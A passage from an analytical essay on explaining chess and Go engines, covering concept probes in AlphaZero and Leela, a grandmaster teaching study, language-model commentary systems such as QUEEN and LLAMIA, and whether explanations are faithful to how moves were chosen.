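A probe can also find only the concept that its labels define. As training went on, AlphaZero's activity fit Stockfish's formula for threats more closely, but the fit got worse again as AlphaZero became stronger still. The probe can't show whether AlphaZero developed a better concept of a threat than Stockfish's formula or came to rely on something else. Guid had a similar problem with Crafty's features, which were related to the bad bishop but were not the same concept.

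Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) took their Go concepts from written comments on games, so programmers did not have to define every term. They could predict from a network's activity which Go terms a commentator would use. But commentators leave out most of what is true of a position, so a probe trained on their comments partly learns what people find worth mentioning.

### Concepts that a network may not use

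A network can contain a concept without using it to evaluate positions. McGrath and colleagues tested this by predicting AlphaZero's value for a position from six of Stockfish's broad concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b).

Each c is a concept's score, each w is its weight, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of AlphaZero's own values. Material and space got clear weights early in training, and king safety, threats and mobility got them later. The sixth concept, imbalance, is a correction for particular combinations of pieces. Its weight stayed close to zero, although a probe could read imbalance from the network's early layers. The probe could no longer read it by the end of the network's main body.

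Pálsson and Björnsson compared how well a probe could read each concept in Stockfish's network with how important the concept was to the network, and found only a moderate correlation. Concepts that are easy to read are somewhat more likely to matter, but ranking concepts by probe accuracy does not reliably rank them by importance. Anyone who uses probes to choose what a written comment should mention has to allow for this.

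A probe can detect a concept that the network does not use, because early layers may compute something that later layers ignore. A network may also use one idea, such as mobility, that usually goes together with another, such as space, and a probe for space will then score well even if the network has no separate use for it. A probe can also miss a concept that the network relies on, if the network represents it in a form too complicated for a simple sum to capture. The weights in the formula above have a similar limitation, since they can divide credit arbitrarily among concepts that rise and fall together.

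Even a correct list of concepts may not explain a particular move. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and examined the networks' policies in the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening. Two of the networks gave the move 3…Nf6 a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred 3…a6. Experts consider the moves about equally good. If all four networks represented king safety and mobility, a player couldn't tell from those concepts alone why the networks preferred different moves.

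To find out whether a network uses a concept, a researcher has to interfere with the network. One could hide the concept from it in training, or change the activity that seems to represent the concept, and see whether the evaluation or the move changes. Atrey and colleagues gave the same advice about bright areas on a video game's screen.

### Look-ahead without a search

Researchers have used this kind of interference to test whether a network looks ahead without a search algorithm. McGrath and colleagues had found early hints that AlphaZero's network does. When they probed it for Stockfish's total score, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange in all 12 positions with the largest errors in White's favour. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for this because its search plays out the exchange. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through an exchange, so its network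 probably has to predict the rest.

One version of Leela's policy network, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the activity on one square and leave the others alone. In activation patching, they run the network on a position with a tactic, then on a slightly altered position where the tactic no longer works, and copy the activity for one square from the second run into the first. Suppose the network favors a check whose purpose is to get a rook to h7 two moves later. If copying the activity for h7 makes the network stop favoring the check, then it was using information stored on a square that only matters later in the line.

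Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, concluded that Leela has learned to look ahead in certain positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continued this work on the same network, again using activation patching. The finding matters for explanation because Leela without search appears to give a player only probabilities. If its activations contain part of a line of play, that line could serve as a reason for the move, and it would have a better claim to process faithfulness than a line from another engine.

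But such a line may not decide the move. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela's priors, the general tendencies to favour certain moves that it acquired in training, can override its look-ahead. Leela may therefore work out a strong continuation and still prefer a different move. An explanation that reported the continuation would then describe something the network computed but leave out what determined its choice. The paper suggests that similar chess networks, including one trained on Stockfish's evaluations, may have the same conflict.

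### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Probes need labels, and people can't label positions for a concept they don't know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using AlphaZero's search in place of a human expert. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector v that gives a weight to each activation in a layer.

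The search produces a line that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rates lower or explores less. Let z⁺ₜ be the activity after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activity at the same point of a rejected line. The method looks for the vector with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, for which

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every t.

Keeping the total small leaves most of the weights at zero, so the vector picks out a few features of the activity. Here is an invented example with only three numbers in a layer.

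| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First position | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Second position | (3, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |

The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the chosen line scores of 2 and 3, and the rejected line scores of 1 and 2. The vector (0, −1, −1) also scores the chosen line higher both times, but its total weight is 2 instead of 1, so the method selects the first vector. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some minimum margin.

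Schut and colleagues also compare the chosen line with lines that branch off from it one or more moves later, which rules out more vectors. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, they reverse the inequality. They can therefore look for preventive ideas, which the Ljubljana tutor usually missed because such ideas are not visible in the position at the end of a line.

The layers of AlphaZero's network are far larger than the one in the example. One layer the researchers used has 16,384 numbers. With that many, it must be easy to find a vector that separates a few lines by chance, so how they filtered the results matters a lot.

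The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late. For each vector, they then looked for prototypes, other positions where the same vector puts AlphaZero's chosen line ahead of a rejected one. They used the prototypes to teach a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of them. The student studied some of the prototypes and then had to choose moves in the rest. A concept counted as teachable if the student did better after studying its prototypes than after studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts, mostly or entirely because each concept needed a suitable student.

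The other filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from directions that are common in the network's activity during grandmaster games, h₁ to hₖ, and then from directions that are common during AlphaZero's own games, a₁ to aₖ. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖².

A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the vector better. A concept had to score above zero for every k the researchers tried, which removed 27.1% of those still left. Out of 1,000 vectors, about 17 would pass both filters.

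### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. In the first phase, the players tried to find the best moves. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. The players never saw a name or description of any concept.

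Schut and colleagues first described this work in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The 2025 version gives these results, counting a puzzle as solved when the player's answer matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

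Every player improved, and the overall rate rose from 25% to 47%. The published table lists the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, but 6 of 16 and 7 of 15 differ by about 9 points. The players did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

### Why the bishop goes to g5 first

An example of one concept shows what the players had to find. A grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which develops a bishop towards the centre, but AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. If Black then attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

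White takes one move longer to reach e3 with 9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3 than with 9.Be3, but Black also uses a move to push the pawn. The resulting positions are therefore the same, with Black to move, except that the pawn is on h6 instead of h7. AlphaZero's line continues 10…O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4, and the knight's move lets Black's bishop attack White's queen. White takes the knight anyway with 13.hxg4, and after 13…Bxd4 14.Bxd4 has given up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together are valued at six. White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were on h7.

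This is an excellent explanation of 9.Bg5. It works like the contrasts in the pawn race, because moving a single pawn one square reverses the verdict. Any strong player can follow it, and it uses only ideas players already have: provoking a weakness, attacking the king and sacrificing material.

The concept itself is much harder to describe. Another puzzle for the same concept is solved by 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move. White later offers a pawn by pushing it to b4, even though White's own king is behind it on b1. In both puzzles a modest move prepares an unusual sacrifice, but that could describe many strong moves. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive aims, but this description is hardly more specific. They admit that the similarity between the two examples may not be immediately clear.

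The grandmaster who received these puzzles solved none of the four before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that people can learn the concept. But if studying the solutions had no effect, and players always had a 25% chance of solving a puzzle (their average in the first phase), a rise from none of four to at least two of four would still happen about 8% of the time. Luck alone would then be expected to produce about one such case among thirteen concepts.

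### Did they learn a machine's concept?

The conclusion that people learned a new concept from AlphaZero depends on four premises.

1. The vectors stand for ideas that guide AlphaZero's choices.
2. Players didn't already have these ideas.
3. The grandmasters solved more puzzles because they had studied AlphaZero's solutions.
4. What they learned from the solutions was the particular concept, not something more general about how AlphaZero plays.

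The experiment with the student network is decent evidence that the vectors mean something. If a vector had picked out unrelated positions, studying some of them shouldn't have helped the student with the others more than studying random positions did. But this only shows that the positions have something in common. Showing that AlphaZero uses the vector when it chooses 9.Bg5 would require suppressing the vector inside the network and seeing whether AlphaZero switches to 9.Be3. Pálsson and Björnsson's result is a reason not to assume the outcome without testing it.

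Novelty is harder to establish. The activity from AlphaZero's games varies in slightly more ways than the activity from grandmaster games, with 8,269 independent directions against 7,857 in one of the layers that the researchers used. This comparison covers only the positions that occur in the games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it could miss an idea that a grandmaster understands but never plays because the risk is too high against a human opponent. The players' comments are better evidence, since they described some moves as "something new" and "not natural", but what surprised them may have been a new combination of familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues accept this for the 9.Bg5 puzzles and count the combination as novel. That is defensible, but it is a more modest claim than finding a concept "outside the sphere of human knowledge".

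The improvement is probably real, though the evidence is weaker than it appears from the paper's statistics. All four players improved, which would happen one time in sixteen if each had been equally likely to get better or worse. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But the standard error can't be that small when players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Even the least spread-out gains that fit those counts have a standard error of about 0.3. The gain would then still be nearly three standard errors above zero, but this calculation treats the thirteen concepts as independent, and the results come from only four people.

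The study describes no control group, so it can't show whether the players improved because of AlphaZero's solutions or because they had become used to the puzzle format. The player who started with no correct answers also gained the most, as would be expected if that first score was partly bad luck. With so few puzzles, the random draw could easily have put harder ones in the first phase.

The weakest premise is that the players learned the particular concepts. The researchers chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the obvious move was probably wrong unusually often. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions can improve by learning to distrust the natural move and look for a strange quiet one. This habit would help in the third phase, whatever the concept, and might hurt in an ordinary game. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue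 that top players always look for unobvious moves, so the effect should be weaker for them. That may be true, but the players missed 39 of the first 52 puzzles, so they could still have improved by looking harder for such moves.

The student network's results are another reason for doubt. After studying the prototypes for one concept, the network also improved on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Studying a concept evidently taught it something broader, and could have done the same for the grandmasters.

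### Could the players say what they had learned?

Schut and colleagues asked the players to write down their thoughts, and the published comments are mostly about individual moves. One grandmaster explained that 21.Qd2 stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects the pawn on f4, and puts the queen on a better square in case White pushes the b-pawn. Players would want this sort of reason from an engine, but none of it also applies to 9.Bg5, and it wouldn't help a reader solve the next puzzle for the same concept.

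The researchers tried to describe the concept themselves by linking its vector to concepts that already have names. They found connections with space (control of territory) and recapturing pieces. These terms are too general to help much, since a player who knows that a move involves space still has to find the move.

Like the young Anand, a player can have a concept without being able to put it into words, so the lack of a description doesn't show that the grandmasters failed to learn anything. But it makes the claim that they learned something harder to check, and the players could pass the idea on only by showing someone else the same puzzles. A researcher could test whether a player has a concept they can't describe by mixing new prototypes of it with equally surprising positions from other concepts and asking the player to sort them.

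A control group could answer most of the other doubts. Half of the players would study prototypes for concept A and half for concept B, and everyone would then solve new puzzles for both. Practice, the format and a general distrust of natural moves should help equally with both sets. If each group improved more on the concept it had studied, the difference would have to come from the concepts. The experiment would need more players than the few who have been world champions, and Schut and colleagues call for a larger study. They note that other players might need a different kind of teaching.

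They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. A grandmaster who preferred 9.Be3 could play out the queen sacrifice with the pawn on h7 and discover why it fails. Go professionals already study with programs this way. Outside researchers can't repeat the search for concepts in AlphaZero because DeepMind has kept its code and games private. But the puzzles from the study are public, so anyone who can find enough strong players could repeat the teaching.

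## Explanations in natural language

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles improved without any written explanation of the concepts behind them. Most players would prefer to have an explanation in words. A language model can write one for any move, but it may be wrong.

Programs write about moves in at least three situations. A commentary program describes a move that someone else has played. A rationale generator gives a reason a person might have had for an agent's action. Other systems explain moves they chose themselves. The same sentence can be fine in one situation and misleading in another. "The bishop goes to g5 to provoke a pawn move" is a good comment if it is accurate about the position, and a good rationale if a sensible player might have thought it. When it comes from the program that chose the move, readers will also take it as the cause of the choice, so it must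 also be faithful to the process that produced the choice.

### Comments on other people's moves

*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) credits Jhamtani and colleagues with the first attempt to learn chess commentary from the web, in 2018. They collected games from the forum GameKnot, where players had commented on individual moves, and trained a neural network to predict the comment from the move. The network produced short, safe remarks such as "Black moves his queen to a safe square."

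Zang, Yu and Wan (2019), in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, trained a chess network together with the text generators to produce five kinds of comment: descriptions of the move, judgements of its quality, comparisons with other moves, plans, and remarks on the wider context. A program can describe a move from the board alone, but it needs alternative moves to make comparisons and possible later moves to discuss plans, both of which the chess network supplied.

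*Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) paired a language model with an ordinary chess engine. The engine rated a move and suggested a better one, and the language model received both as labels. When the engine suggested castling, the model wrote "Still not the best move here (5.O-O is best), but ok." The engine had supplied the verdict and the alternative, but no reason for either. Another move was labelled "excellent", and the model called it "a move which precedes all the preceding Knight maneuvers". The model had to make up that description because the engine had supplied only the praise.

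### Reasons a person might have given

In the arcade game Frogger, a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained a program to give the reason a person would most likely have given for each move if that person had been controlling the frog. They point out that people often lack access to the reasons for their own behaviour and make up plausible ones when asked, and that listeners still learn something from these. They call the program's output "rationalization" because "explanation" implies an accurate account of how the agent decided. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) uses the word "rationale" instead, because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses.

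For the first version, twelve people thought aloud while they played. The researchers turned their 225 remarks into rules for generating sentences, and a network learned to pick the right kind of sentence for each situation. It was right 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map, compared with at most 20% for always choosing the most common kind. According to *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), 53 people then watched videos of three agents that played identically. One gave rationales, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. As expected, people found the rationales more satisfying, since the other two agents gave no reasons in words.

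The second version learned directly from what people said. Sixty people played a Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each action so they could explain it, which produced more than 2,000 examples. One form of the network received only a 7 × 7 window around the frog, and the other received the whole screen. Both also received the frog's position, its last action and the number of lives left. When the frog moved right, the window form generated the explanation that there were cars to the left and in front, while the whole-screen form generated the explanation that it wanted to be more centred, to have more time to react.

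In Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues' *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, 128 people each watched five videos and rated three rationales for every action: one chosen at random from the human players' rationales, one from the network, and the human one that three researchers had agreed was best. People rated whether each rationale seemed human, justified the action, gave them confidence in the agent and helped them understand why it acted as it did. The network's rationales did much better than the random ones and worse than the best human ones. Some people took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author. Ehsan and colleagues also report a second study, in which people generally preferred the more detailed rationales for forming a stable idea of how the agent behaved.

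These ratings can be high even when the rationale is wrong about the agent. The network gets no information about how the agent chose its action, so it produces the same rationale for the same action on the same screen whether the agent planned the action or moved at random. The preference for detail makes this worse. Ehsan and colleagues found that an agent could learn to play well while seeing only a small window around the frog, so a rationale based on the whole screen can mention a log that such an agent never saw. They accept the loss of accuracy in return for speed and readability, and suggest adding other methods where people need a more accurate account.

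### Giving a language model the right concepts

Kim and colleagues returned to commentary with a much better writer, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and tried to tell it what to write about. They used the kind of probe that McGrath's group had used on AlphaZero. Stockfish 8 scored 200,000 positions on its old terms, such as king safety and passed pawns. For each term, Kim and colleagues took the 10,000 positions with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and found the direction v in Leela's activity that best separated the two groups. If z is Leela's activity for a position, the change that a move makes to the concept is

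change = v · z(after) − v · z(before).

The prompt includes the concepts that change most, an engine's evaluation, and a list of the attacks on the opponent's pieces. In one example, Black's queen moves to d3. Given only the evaluation, GPT-4o incorrectly wrote that the queen threatened to take a rook on f1. Given the concepts "pawns", "Black's passed pawns" and "White's king safety", it wrote that the move prepares to advance the passed pawn on c3.

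Five players with an average Chess.com rating of 1776 judged comments on 50 moves. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Completeness | Average words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players on GameKnot | 0.62 | 0.30 | 15.6 |
| Jhamtani and colleagues' network | 0.63 | 0.15 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.40 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with evaluation | 0.43 | 0.49 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 28.5 |

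The oldest program has the highest correctness score because its comments contain so little that could be wrong. Concepts let GPT-4o write three times as much at nearly the same level of correctness. Most of the improvement is in simple errors. References to illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 46% to 20%, and the list of attacks may have contributed to this. Tactical errors fell from 46% to 26%. But errors about long-term advantages stayed at 28%, and errors in the overall judgement rose from 32% to 34%. The lack of improvement there is disappointing, since concepts like king safety and passed pawns are supposed to help with these judgements.

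One likely reason is that the method compares the positions before and after a move. Like the Ljubljana tutor, it can report that king safety improved when every sensible move would have improved it. The probes are also less reliable than their average accuracy of 91% suggests, because Kim and colleagues trained and tested them only on extreme positions, leaving out the middle 90%. And as McGrath's group found with AlphaZero, a probe may detect a concept that the network does not use in its evaluation.

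Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their raters were experienced players, while the people who need commentary most are beginners. The raters also agreed only moderately about correctness, and much less about whether a comment was relevant, complete or clear.

### Joining a chess network to a language model

A commentary program explains moves chosen by a person or another program. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces QUEEN, a system that chooses a move itself, predicts the best line and explains both. QUEEN combines a 240-million-parameter version of Leela with SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model with about 3 billion parameters.

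The two networks are connected by cross-attention, which lets the language model draw on Leela's activity for every word it writes. If h is the language model's activity at the current word and eₛ is Leela's activity for square s, then, in simplified form,

new h = h + tanh(g) · Σ aₛWeₛ.

The weights aₛ add up to 1 and set how much the current word draws on each square. W converts Leela's numbers into a form the language model can use. The gate g starts at zero, so the connection adds nothing at first, and training gradually opens the gate. QUEEN has 16 of these connections, which link Leela's layers to every second layer in most of the language model.

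At first the language model couldn't interpret what it received, so Bhaskar and colleagues froze both networks and trained the connections on questions whose answers a program could check. The early questions were about where the pieces are. Later ones covered which pieces can give check, or which would attack and defend d5 after White pushes a pawn to e4. Some were about positions up to eight moves ahead. On new questions, the system located pieces correctly 99.97% of the time, even in future positions, and correctly answered 96% of the questions about how pieces would interact in those positions.

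Bhaskar and colleagues next trained the system on explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote explanations for 15,000 positions, and they kept the 8,602 whose recommended move was legal and didn't lower the player's expected result by 10 percentage points or more. After this training, the system had an estimated rating of 1782.

### Merging three explanations into one

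The rest of QUEEN's improvement came from seven rounds of a procedure modelled on minimax, which can be written as

v(s) = max −v(s after a move),

where each v is from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. In one of QUEEN's published explanations, White can play 13.Qc2, 13.a3 or 13.e4. Suppose the resulting positions are worth −0.54, 0 and +0.32 pawns to Black. The position is then worth 0.54 to White, who should play 13.Qc2.

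Bhaskar and colleagues do the same with text. The system proposes three moves and explains the position that follows each one. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into a single explanation of the original position, including why one move is best and what is wrong with the others. The system then trains on the merged text, so it learns to write explanations without a search that previously required searching one move ahead.

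Stockfish supervises much of this procedure. If all three proposed moves are poor, it replaces the worst with its own choice. If the system makes a mistake in one of the resulting positions, the procedure starts again from that position, where the problem may be easier. Bhaskar and colleagues keep a merged explanation only if its line improves on the system's earlier line at the first move where the two differ. They also replace the numerical evaluation with Stockfish's. A typical round produces about 250,000 examples.

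The estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 overall, but fell from 2539 to 2434 in the fifth round. When either Leela or the questions were removed, the system lost every game after the first explanations, even though the version without Leela received a full list of the pieces instead.

Bhaskar and colleagues also built a version that replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's role with a program that wrote sentences based on Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. The program searched a few moves ahead, added mistakes that the human-like network Maia rated as plausible, and used templates to describe up to three of the largest changes in evaluation terms such as mobility and pawn structure. This version was stronger than the original at each of the first four stages, with a rating that began at 2115 and reached 2497. Stockfish no longer uses these readable terms to choose its moves, but they can still help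 train a system that plays and explains.

### How good are QUEEN's explanations?

Bhaskar and colleagues tested accuracy, the quality of the predicted lines, and the prose. For the ratings, they had each model play 32 games against eight engines. They also used Stockfish to check 1,000 positions from ordinary games for mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the prose from 1 to 5, and the last column gives its scores for use of chess concepts.

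| Model | Estimated rating | First move not a mistake | Whole line without a mistake | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 2.94 |
| C1-4B | 514 | 38.8% | not given | 2.16 |

QUEEN is clearly the strongest player in the table. The ratings are on the Lichess scale for fast games, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Each rating is based on 32 games and could easily be off by a hundred points, but QUEEN's lead over the other models is far larger. C1-4B, a chess model of similar size, lost all its games, so its rating is only nominal.

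QUEEN's first move is almost always sound, but a third of its lines contain a mistake, and its lead over Gemini is much smaller for lines than for first moves. A reader who follows a line to find out why the first move works will often come across a mistake by White or the opponent.

The score for concepts is worse. On the judge's scale, a 3 means that an explanation is generally right but has serious errors about patterns and themes, and a 2 means that it consists mostly of such errors. The published explanation of 13.Qc2, for example, describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. It also calls Black's two bishops an asset without mentioning that White has two as well, on d3 and f2.

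Such errors can persist because of how QUEEN is trained. Stockfish checks the moves and the evaluation, so bad moves tend to disappear over the seven rounds, but nothing checks whether a move described as a "fork" is one. The model that merges the explanations is instructed not to add or correct any chess content, so it passes false descriptions on, and the next version of QUEEN trains on them. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

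GPT-5.6 Sol rated the prose, with no human raters. Sol was also one of the models compared and had written QUEEN's first examples. It may favour its own style, which could account for some of its lead over QUEEN. But Gemini and Luna also scored higher than QUEEN on concepts, and a bias towards Sol's own style should not help Gemini. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that QUEEN produces better explanations than the leading general models. Their results support this for moves and, more weakly, for lines, but not for the ideas in the prose.

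### Reading the engine instead of its report

*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to connect a language model to Leela. The system, LLAMIA, can query Leela about the current position or the position after a candidate move. Leela returns a short text with its best moves and their probabilities and values. LLAMIA also receives 32 lists of numbers, which a small network computes from one of Leela's last layers and which LLAMIA uses like extra words in its reasoning.

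Harini and colleagues trained a second system in the same way but gave it only the text. They call the difference in performance "verbalization debt", meaning the performance lost by putting what an engine has computed into words. With the largest language model, LLAMIA scored 0.75 on commentary for whole games, and the text-only system scored 0.40. When they shuffled the 32 lists, LLAMIA's scores fell towards those of the text-only system, so the benefit seems to come from Leela's information rather than from the extra room for computation.

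When writing commentary, LLAMIA most often tried a hypothetical move, queried Leela about the resulting position and compared it with the original, while the text-only system usually just adopted Leela's top move. LLAMIA's approach would better serve a player who asks "why not this move?"

Harini and colleagues had people judge the commentary, which Bhaskar and colleagues didn't. Twelve players rated at least 1700 compared the two systems' comments and preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of 180 judgements. LLAMIA led by 1.7 points for strategic insight and 1.1 points for accuracy. Harini and colleagues describe the two systems' accuracy as comparable, but the gap in accuracy is about two-thirds as large as the gap in strategic insight.

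A list of moves and probabilities is a poor summary of a position. Text that also described threats, weaknesses and the replies to natural alternatives might close some of the gap between the text-only system and LLAMIA. LLAMIA also did better on comments about single moves, but that score measures how many words and phrases match a human comment. Kim and colleagues found that such scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings of a comment's relevance, and a slightly negative one with their ratings of its completeness.

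QUEEN and LLAMIA both avoid reducing the engine to a short report, but QUEEN has to justify its own choice, while LLAMIA comments on other people's games, so its commentary only has to be right about the position.

### Right moves with wrong explanations in Go

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, trained a general language model to play Go by reasoning in ordinary language. Their model, LoGos, first learned from about 10 million positions analysed by the Go program KataGo and turned into text using templates. It also learned from 100,000 human comments and many worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. It then practised predicting moves and got a reward for each answer.

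If LoGos picks KataGo's top move, its reward is

r = 1 − 0.1 · 10d / (1 + 10d),

where d is the error in its estimate of the winning chances. An estimate that is off by five percentage points gives a reward of about 0.97. A move outside KataGo's top ten gets 0.1 as long as the answer has the right format. The reward doesn't depend on the analysis in between, so a careful analysis and a nonsensical one earn the same if they end with the same move and number.

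The larger version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6% of test positions, slightly more often than a network trained to imitate top amateurs and professionals. Strong amateur players then examined a sample of LoGos's answers.

| | Explanation correct | Explanation ambiguous | Explanation incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move correct | 121 | 60 | 37 |
| Move incorrect | 4 | 1 | 3 |

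LoGos chose the right move in 96.5% of its answers, but only a little over half of its explanations were right. Even when the move was right, one explanation in six was wrong and more than a quarter were too vague to judge. LoGos sometimes misused Go's technical terms, of which there are more than 600. It also used phrases like "establishing strong positional influence", which fits many moves in the opening and so gives little reason to prefer any of them.

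### Does stronger play make better explanations?

Bhaskar and colleagues argue, with good reason, that the quality of an explanation depends on the quality of the move it explains. If a system recommends a move that loses a rook, its explanation of why the move is best must contain a false claim, however well it reads. In a difficult position, a system has to find the opponent's best reply before it can accurately explain what a move achieves.

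Giving a language model the answer only partly makes up for its not knowing the game well. GPT-4o's correctness score rose from 0.36 to 0.43 when Kim and colleagues gave it an engine's evaluation. A weak player can still explain an easy position well, so playing strength matters most where the right move is hard to find.

A strong player can still give wrong reasons for the right move, as LoGos often did. Luna plays almost 900 points worse than QUEEN but scores slightly higher on concepts. A system's playing strength seems to limit how accurate its explanations can be, and they may fall far short of that limit if its training rewards only moves.

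A rating also cannot show that the reason a program gives for a move is the actual cause, because the rating depends only on moves. QUEEN's rating would still be 2697 if someone replaced every reason in its explanations with a random sentence and left the moves alone. Press and Golubev's score for motifs has a similar limit.

QUEEN's explanations might play no part in its choice of moves if it had learned to copy Leela's preferred move and add a justification afterwards. To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues collected 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves and found that QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. This rules out simple copying, but a slightly distorted copy of Leela's preferences would also produce many disagreements when five moves are almost equally good, and QUEEN could invent reasons for its own choices as easily as for Leela's.

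QUEEN writes its analysis before it states its final recommendation, so the analysis could influence the move. But in the published explanation, QUEEN names 13.Qc2 as best right after a general description of the position, and then explains what is wrong with 13.e4 and 13.a3. The network may already have compared the three moves internally, but the written comparison comes too late to have produced the choice.

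## Is the explanation faithful to the decision?

QUEEN's reasons for 13.Qc2 could be true of the position and still have played no part in the choice. Checking such an explanation requires three kinds of evidence. A chess program can check whether the explanation is accurate, because most claims about a board are either true or false. To check behavioural faithfulness, a researcher has to change the position so that the stated reason no longer applies and see whether the program still makes the move. Process faithfulness is the hardest to check, because it requires evidence from inside the program, such as a record of its search or an experiment on its network.

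### Three hard cases

White has a king on g1, a queen on d2, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on b3, a rook on a8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White plays 1.Qd8+. Black's only legal reply is 1…Rxd8, and 2.Rxd8 is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape.

If Stockfish plays 1.Qd8+, this line seems to be the whole reason. The line is accurate, and it fits Stockfish's behaviour. If Black's pawn were on h6 instead of h7, the king could escape, White would lose a queen for a rook, and Stockfish would play something else. The line also describes how Stockfish chose the move, since the search reaches the checkmate and passes its score back to the first move.

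The match is less complete in other cases. If Black had three defences, the reason for the move would be that all three fail, but the principal variation shows only one. If Leela played the same move without searching, its network might have responded to a familiar pattern and never worked out the line. Bhaskar and colleagues treat an accurate line as evidence that a model can reason about the consequences that distinguish similar moves. That is reasonable, but a model that can work out a line may still choose its move in some other way.

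For a tablebase move, the explanation "This move delays defeat the longest" meets all three standards, but it would not have helped Berliner and Day. A claim about how the move was chosen also has to specify which process it describes, because one program calculated the number in the table and another later read it. A neural network similarly has two stages, training and use, and describing one does not explain the other.

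In the third case, an engine moves a knight from c3 to d5. A commentator correctly writes that no pawn can drive the knight away from this fine central square. But the engine chose the move because the knight threatens to go to c7, where it would attack both the king on e8 and the rook on a8. To test the comment, someone could put the rook on c8, where it guards c7. If the engine then chooses another move, the comment doesn't fit the engine's behaviour, even though it is still true.

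If the engine still plays the knight to d5 when there is no fork, the fork may nevertheless have decided the original choice, because the square may be good enough to justify the move on its own. A reason such as the quality of the square can therefore pass a behavioural test without having influenced the original choice, and only a record of the original search could reveal this.

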